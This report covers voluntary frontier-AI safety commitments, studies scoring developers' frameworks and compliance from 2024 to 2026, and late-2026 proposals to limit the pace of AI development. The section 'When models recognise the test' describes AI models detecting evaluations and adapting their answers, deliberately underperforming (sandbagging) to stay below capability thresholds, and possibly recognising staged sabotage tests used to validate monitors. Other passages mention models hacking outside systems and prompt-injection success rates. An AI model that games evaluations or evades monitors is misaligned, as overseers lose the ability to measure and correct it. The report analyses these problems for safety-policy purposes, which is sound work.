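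The argument about defence is a good reason to give defenders a model quickly, but a much weaker reason to give it to everybody. Downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber tests, so a power company that gets a closed model a month before the public does has roughly five to eight months to repair its systems before attackers can download something similar. A long compulsory review that kept the model from defenders would use up some of that time. Project Glasswing showed that a developer can give defenders early access without releasing the model to everybody.

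Voluntary arrangements also start sooner. The agencies completed their framework in two months, while the European Union's AI Act came into force two years before the Commission could enforce its rules for models. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, but the six signatories could begin theirs this year. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

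The case for self-policing is harder to make after the summer of 2026. OpenAI did slow its own work in August without a legal order. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. An internal team that wants to hold back a model also has to persuade people who have a great deal to gain from releasing it. Basu, who relays the Times report, writes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

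*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Outside auditors don't fully resolve these objections, because the company hires them. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but her question is fair because the accord doesn't say what qualifies an auditor.

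The government has a better reason to keep the tests secret than the framework. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments would learn what it considers dangerous. Those risks don't explain why the White House has withheld the framework, an unclassified document about procedure. The White House could also publish how many models were submitted, how long each review took and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found. None of this would reveal a threshold. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a developer submits all of its models or none.

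Publication would not make the promises enforceable, but it would let customers, journalists and Congress compare them with what companies do. Anthropic's roadmap isn't binding either, but outsiders can see which goals the company has missed. If a large developer among the signatories wrote the accord's four layers into the safety framework it publishes in California, SB 53 would make them enforceable without a federal law.

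## Did developers keep their targets? Studies from 2024 to 2026

Whether developers kept their safety promises is a separate question from what they promised and from whether the risk fell. A developer can ignore a strict safety framework or fully comply with a lax one, so the text doesn't show how much danger the public is in. Researchers know most about the promises, because the frameworks are public.

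### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed study of the promises comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identification (how a company finds dangers), analysis (its risk tolerance and thresholds), treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and governance (who decides and who checks).

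Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 marks for consistency.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
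| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best text any of the twelve had written on each point. It would score three times the median of 18 percent. The gap between its score and the median is widest in governance, where companies could borrow board risk committees and internal audits from banking but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company gets 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

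On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models got the highest mark. Those smaller developers may have better ideas, but it is also easier for a company far from the frontier to promise demanding measures, because it doesn't expect to need them soon.

Almost all the frameworks shared some gaps. Nine scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse filters, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

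### How one mark is made

Each criterion gets one of seven marks, from 0 percent (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100 percent (exemplary). One criterion is whether a framework describes, at least in words, the most harm the company will accept for each danger it covers.

| Company | What its framework contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud | 75% |
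| xAI | A figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but nothing for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | 10% |

To meet a stricter criterion, a company must state both the severity and the probability of the harm it would accept, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company scored above 10 percent on it. OpenAI scored 10 percent because it put numbers on severe harm, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

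Two further criteria concern how a company chose its tolerance, and nearly every company scored zero on them. Combining all four criteria lowers Meta's score from 75 percent to 22 percent for risk tolerance as a whole, still the highest in the study. Critics complained in 2023 that the first policies left risk tolerance undefined, and that criticism still applied two years and ten frameworks later.

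### Wording that got weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the two versions can be compared line by line. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August the promise of outside tests had gone, and xAI said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

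The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of what would meet one of its research thresholds. The third version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company cite how little risk it adds, compared with its competitors, as a reason to release a model.

The Seoul commitments, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, allow a company to change its approach but require it to explain why in public. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI and Google made, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause rule. If that finding is right, xAI and Google broke the commitment to explain their changes, a small breach that they could easily have avoided.

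### Counting elements and comparing standards

METR checked only whether each framework contained a given element. In its December 2025 comparison, all twelve frameworks described safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Nine had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. Only seven developers said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, which is worrying because a threshold is of little use if the tests miss the ability.

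Such a count can make a weak promise look strong. xAI is among the nine with conditions for stopping a release, but its framework says xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. The count also includes Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped the pause rule.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. Under the standards, an organisation should define risk, justify its criteria and translate test results into severity and likelihood. The frameworks often leave these steps implicit. Most also do not specify whether the people responsible for safety will get enough staff and money, which is a minimum under the standards.

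But the comparison also found faults in the standards. Their writers didn't have frontier AI in mind, the text is often abstract, and ISO reviews each standard only every five years. The frameworks include useful features that the general standards rarely or never contain, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by outsiders.

Both studies conclude that thresholds lack a stated link to risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common, because Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both. He also led the earlier paper that the 65 criteria come from.

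### Compliance with the White House commitments

Evidence about conduct is harder to get because outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, using the companies' own public documents up to the end of that year. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

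The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with four.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, which can't be right because the other five companies earned at most two of three points each, so the average can be no higher than 10 of 48 possible points, or 21 percent.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government or tested for every danger the commitments listed.

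The highest average, 92.2 percent for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well companies did. Half of them didn't make models that produce sound or pictures, so most of that half passed without doing anything. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, which could reflect secrecy as easily as neglect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The members may be more careful, or they may just publish more. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway. Partly to settle that question, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public progress report, for example after six months.

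### Compliance with the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promises were more specific, and companies openly broke the simplest one. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported after the February 2025 deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Meta had published a framework by then, so falling short didn't always mean having no framework.

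In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no full published framework at Mistral or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), more than two years after both signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral may have sent one privately to the EU's AI Office, since it signed the Code of Practice, but that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish.

### Late reports, short tests and delayed releases

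In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those limits.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. They may have, but automated tests are least likely to find dangers nobody has thought to test for.

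Developers' internal conduct is even harder to observe. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

Developers have delayed models too, but not always because of their own rules. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July. A few weeks earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic had judged the model's safeguards good enough for general use, but the government evidently disagreed. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra that August is better evidence that a framework affected a developer's decision, because the company's own threshold triggered it.

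### The AI Safety Index

The Index is meant to cover both what companies promise and what they do. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's final result.

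Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. The timing supports that reading for the United States, but less so for Europe, where the Commission gained its enforcement powers a month later.

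The Index is already partly out of date because it predates the disclosures about models that escaped their tests and the risk policy that DeepSeek published in December. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns readers not to treat a grade as certification that a company's models work safely in practice.

### Objections to the scorecards

The weights that graders choose can change the ranking. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point in the SaferAI study, but if risk analysis counted twice as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 32.2 to 31.6. If governance were excluded, G42 would fall from third place to fifth. G42's position deserves extra care because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

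They addressed doubts about judgement by publishing a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for every mark, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result. The Index is harder to check, because its reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and their individual grades stay confidential. The Future of Life Institute says this discretion lets experts emphasise what matters most, but concedes that it makes grading somewhat less consistent.

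The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so grades depend partly on agreeing with the institute. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questions.

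Companies may do more than they publish. A developer has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and cautious lawyers may delete promises that engineers keep anyway. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but say their criteria cover what a company ought to publish, since outsiders can't hold it to a promise they haven't seen. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about securing model weights. At least one company had published evidence on each of their indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping a thief.

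The SaferAI study can also overrate companies, because it checks whether a process exists and not whether it is any good. A company that sets a threshold far too high still scores well for having one.

Aviation and nuclear power may be the wrong models for AI, since their engineers have decades of accident records to draw on. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in a young field. They also argue that AI needs stricter planning because developers may not get to learn from small accidents first. Their better reply is that a company could score 54 percent using only text that other AI developers have already published.

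The rankings are the least reliable part of these studies. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it assessed much more than frameworks. The individual findings are more reliable because they don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. For example, none of the twelve frameworks states an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

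### Whether the risk fell

No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale these frameworks describe, but that is weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 percent a year, far more than any government would accept, the chance of getting through the three years since Anthropic's first policy without one would still have been 73 percent (0.9³). At 1 percent a year, it would have been 97 percent. Aviation regulators can judge safety from accident records because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year.

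Past results are also a poor guide when models keep changing. A safeguard that was never needed in 2024, because the model couldn't help an attacker much, has not really been tested.

Direct measurements of safeguards are more informative, and their results are mixed. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that models had become somewhat better at resisting prompt injections, inputs designed to get around their safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries are independent, each one succeeds only about 7 percent of the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so a defence that stops most single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues also say that the evidence on how safeguards perform in the real world still has important gaps, partly because developers replace their models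 so quickly.

Better safeguards may not reduce risk if AI use grows faster than they improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that benchmarks, company policies and safety institutes had all multiplied, but more slowly than AI use grew.

### When models recognise the test

Threshold decisions rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, which is getting harder to defend. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The same month, The Decoder reported that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to OpenAI.

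If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage, it can ordinarily be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent, since a higher rate would produce at least one case 95 percent of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. With no sabotage in 40 tests, the true rate could be as high as 7 percent.

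This is close to the worst case. A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. It may also have the same suspicion in ordinary use, so its good behaviour in tests could continue there. But the developer needs to tell these possibilities apart, and can't do so just from test results that show no problems.

The problem also affects tests of ability. A model that deliberately does badly can appear to be below a capability threshold it has crossed, so the developer never applies the stronger safeguards. A developer can allow for this by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule the ability out, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. That works reasonably well for weapons advice, because filters can run outside the model and don't depend on its honesty. It works less well against sabotage by a model inside the company, because the developer judges its monitors partly by how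 well they catch the model in staged sabotage attempts, which the model may also recognise as tests.

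## October to December 2026: proposals to limit the pace of development

Most safety targets apply to one model at a time. A developer tests the model, compares the results with a threshold and adds safeguards if needed. In the autumn of 2026, several leading developers argued that the industry should also limit how fast models improve.

Supporters of a limit argue that safety work takes time. A company that needs four months to examine a model thoroughly can just keep up if it trains a new one every four months. If AI tools then let it train a model every two months, it will train six in a year but have time to examine only three of them thoroughly, even if none of the six fails a test.

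In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic treated the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

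### The evidence on pace

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, tracks "time horizons" on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year:

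2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. These figures measure what finished models can do but don't show why models improve, since more chips, better methods and AI doing the research could all produce the same trend.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra compute and investment.

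In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This need not contradict the October finding, because AI could be doing a growing share of the research while progress stays at the same rate, for example if the remaining problems are harder. Kavukcuoglu did not say how fast the lab was progressing, so his remark is much weaker evidence about pace than the index.

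METR had more direct evidence from Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate covers one company and the kind of task that is easiest to score, so Google DeepMind's different result could also be right.

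### Anthropic's finding about its own research

In August, Anthropic had said that none of its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, which depends mainly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It changed that judgement in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
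|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

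The last two statements are consistent because they are about different things. The system card is about one model, Mythos 5.2, which does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The amendment is about the speed of progress across several models, and the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic can therefore reach the threshold by forecasting a doubling, before it has any model that qualifies.

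It makes sense to count forecasts because faster progress appears in test scores only after the research that caused it, so a rule that waits for the scores will start late. The August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Such estimates are surely too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

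But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, the amendment doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Investors who read the amendment learned of the change before most of the public did.

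Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, though the policy commits it to a delay if it clearly leads every rival in reaching this level. Amodei has since written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he doesn't think Anthropic has such a lead.

### What the November pause covers

On 30 November, Amodei announced several voluntary restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some news reports did not distinguish between them. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) says the six-week delay applies to a model's release, but the delay applies to the start of training.

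| Restriction | What Anthropic holds back | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Improvement in the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
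| Waiting period | Use of each model that advances the frontier in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training, though Anthropic may lengthen the period |

Development inside Anthropic therefore continues. The company can still research better methods, and its staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

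Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay resembles the rule Anthropic dropped in February, which required training to wait for safeguards, except that Anthropic now chooses when to start and stop waiting.

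Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons grow by about 30 percent in six weeks, so a delay to all of Anthropic's work would matter. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, estimates that delaying just one stage of training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

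The delay didn't frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day of trading is weak evidence, especially as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise gives other companies less reason to assume that a short delay will hurt their share price.

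### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further. He wants a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
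- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and would check that its controls work as described.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
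- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would either limit the compute that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

All five would apply before a model is released to the public, including during testing, when most of the summer's incidents happened. This would fill a gap in the June executive order and probably in the EU's AI Act.

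Amodei prefers the thresholds to the compute limit because they reward companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the compute limit. The thresholds require someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, which developers and their critics have disagreed about since 2023. An inspector could measure compute more easily, but limiting it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

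The power to block models has a similar weakness. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather have the government make those judgements than the companies.

Johnson reports that Amodei would let the federal standards centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. The centre currently tests models only with their developers' consent, so Congress would have to give it new powers and presumably many more staff.

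### How the speed limit would work

AI companies have used models to write code and filter data for years, and Amodei sees no danger in that. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes that a company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

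The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In a 90-day wait, they do 90 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken 60 days with the new model:

90 − (90 ÷ 1.5) = 30 days lost

If the new model would make them three times as fast, the same wait sets them back 60 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up its research most, which is useful in a rule meant to limit the pace of development.

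Lifland's more detailed estimates of the effect are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

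The statistician Olle Häggström makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the loss of human control, and progress stops during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. Häggström thinks that is hopelessly short. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors have to do the same.

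Measuring capability gains is likely to cause more trouble than the length of the wait. Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose the law requires a wait when a model scores at least 10 percent higher on an index than the previous model. Three updates of 9 percent each would raise the score by about 30 percent (1.09³ = 1.295) without triggering a wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

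It would also have to decide which research the rule forbids. Anthropic exempts safety work, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. Embedded evaluators could inspect records of who used the new model and for what. This is probably the only practical way to enforce the rule, because a government that saw only finished models would not know how a company had used them.

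### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of general capability in November that could help with this. It comes from perplexity, which describes how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining. Each time the model predicts the next token, it gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −ln p. A model that gives the right token a 50 percent probability every time has a loss of:

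−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's plan. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss, which falls as models improve, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

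A limit on general capability is an if-then commitment for dangers nobody has identified yet. It might protect against an ability that nobody thought to test for, which a capability threshold for biological weapons would not. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

Publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors see where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. Anthropic responded on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve but warned that a complete system of limits would have to make up for several drawbacks of the measure.

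One problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the values of −ln p add up to 1,050 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other's splits it into 2,000, the first model's loss is 0.70 and the second's is about 0.53, so the second appears to be far past the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The companies could avoid the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters in an agreed text.

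The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning done after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, at the same perplexity, open-weight reasoning models' scores on a broad capability index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

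### Microsoft's call for mandatory testing

Microsoft, which didn't sign the White House accord in September, asked for binding rules in December. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release. Companies and outside evaluators would also test them.

Microsoft would allow AI-assisted research directed by people but limit autonomous AI research, with stricter safeguards and limits as systems became more autonomous and capable. Legislation would also give governments powers in advance to deal with unforeseen dangers. They could first ask for more information or tests, then, if necessary, restrict access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control.

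| | Amodei | Pachocki | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the limit | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | Perplexity and other measurements | Rising autonomy, capability and risk |
| What happens then | A wait before using the model for research, or a block on training or deployment | No further scaling past the limit until monitoring improves | Stronger safeguards, then restrictions that can extend to computing power |
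| Who decides | A government agency | Developers, through a shared industry standard | Governments |

Microsoft's plan also covers companies that don't build frontier models. Providers would check who is buying very large amounts of compute or access to dangerous capabilities. Every AI agent would have an identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. High-risk systems would have an external "safety brake" that could pause or shut them down. These controls don't depend on a model's honesty, which is an advantage when models can recognise tests.

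Microsoft's approach is more flexible than Amodei's fixed waiting period, but it makes it harder for a company to predict what the law will require next year. The waiting period is easier to understand and would probably be easier to enforce. The two could be combined, with the waiting period as the first of Microsoft's graduated limits.

### The argument over slowing down

Amodei's first essay won quick support. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Parekh also lists Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as supporters, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Agreeing that the industry should slow down has no consequences for a company until someone proposes a rule. Meta signed the White House accord, which applies controls during training but doesn't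 limit the pace of development.

Some critics doubt that Amodei should be setting the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this concern by giving the decisions to a government agency, though Anthropic would still have helped to write the agency's rules.

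Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The main argument against slowing down is that rivals would continue. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

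Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On Lifland's figures, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay fully automated research by about two months, so the United States could adopt it alone and keep most of that lead. The later milestone could be delayed by up to five months, which would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three export-control bills that Mowshowitz supports.

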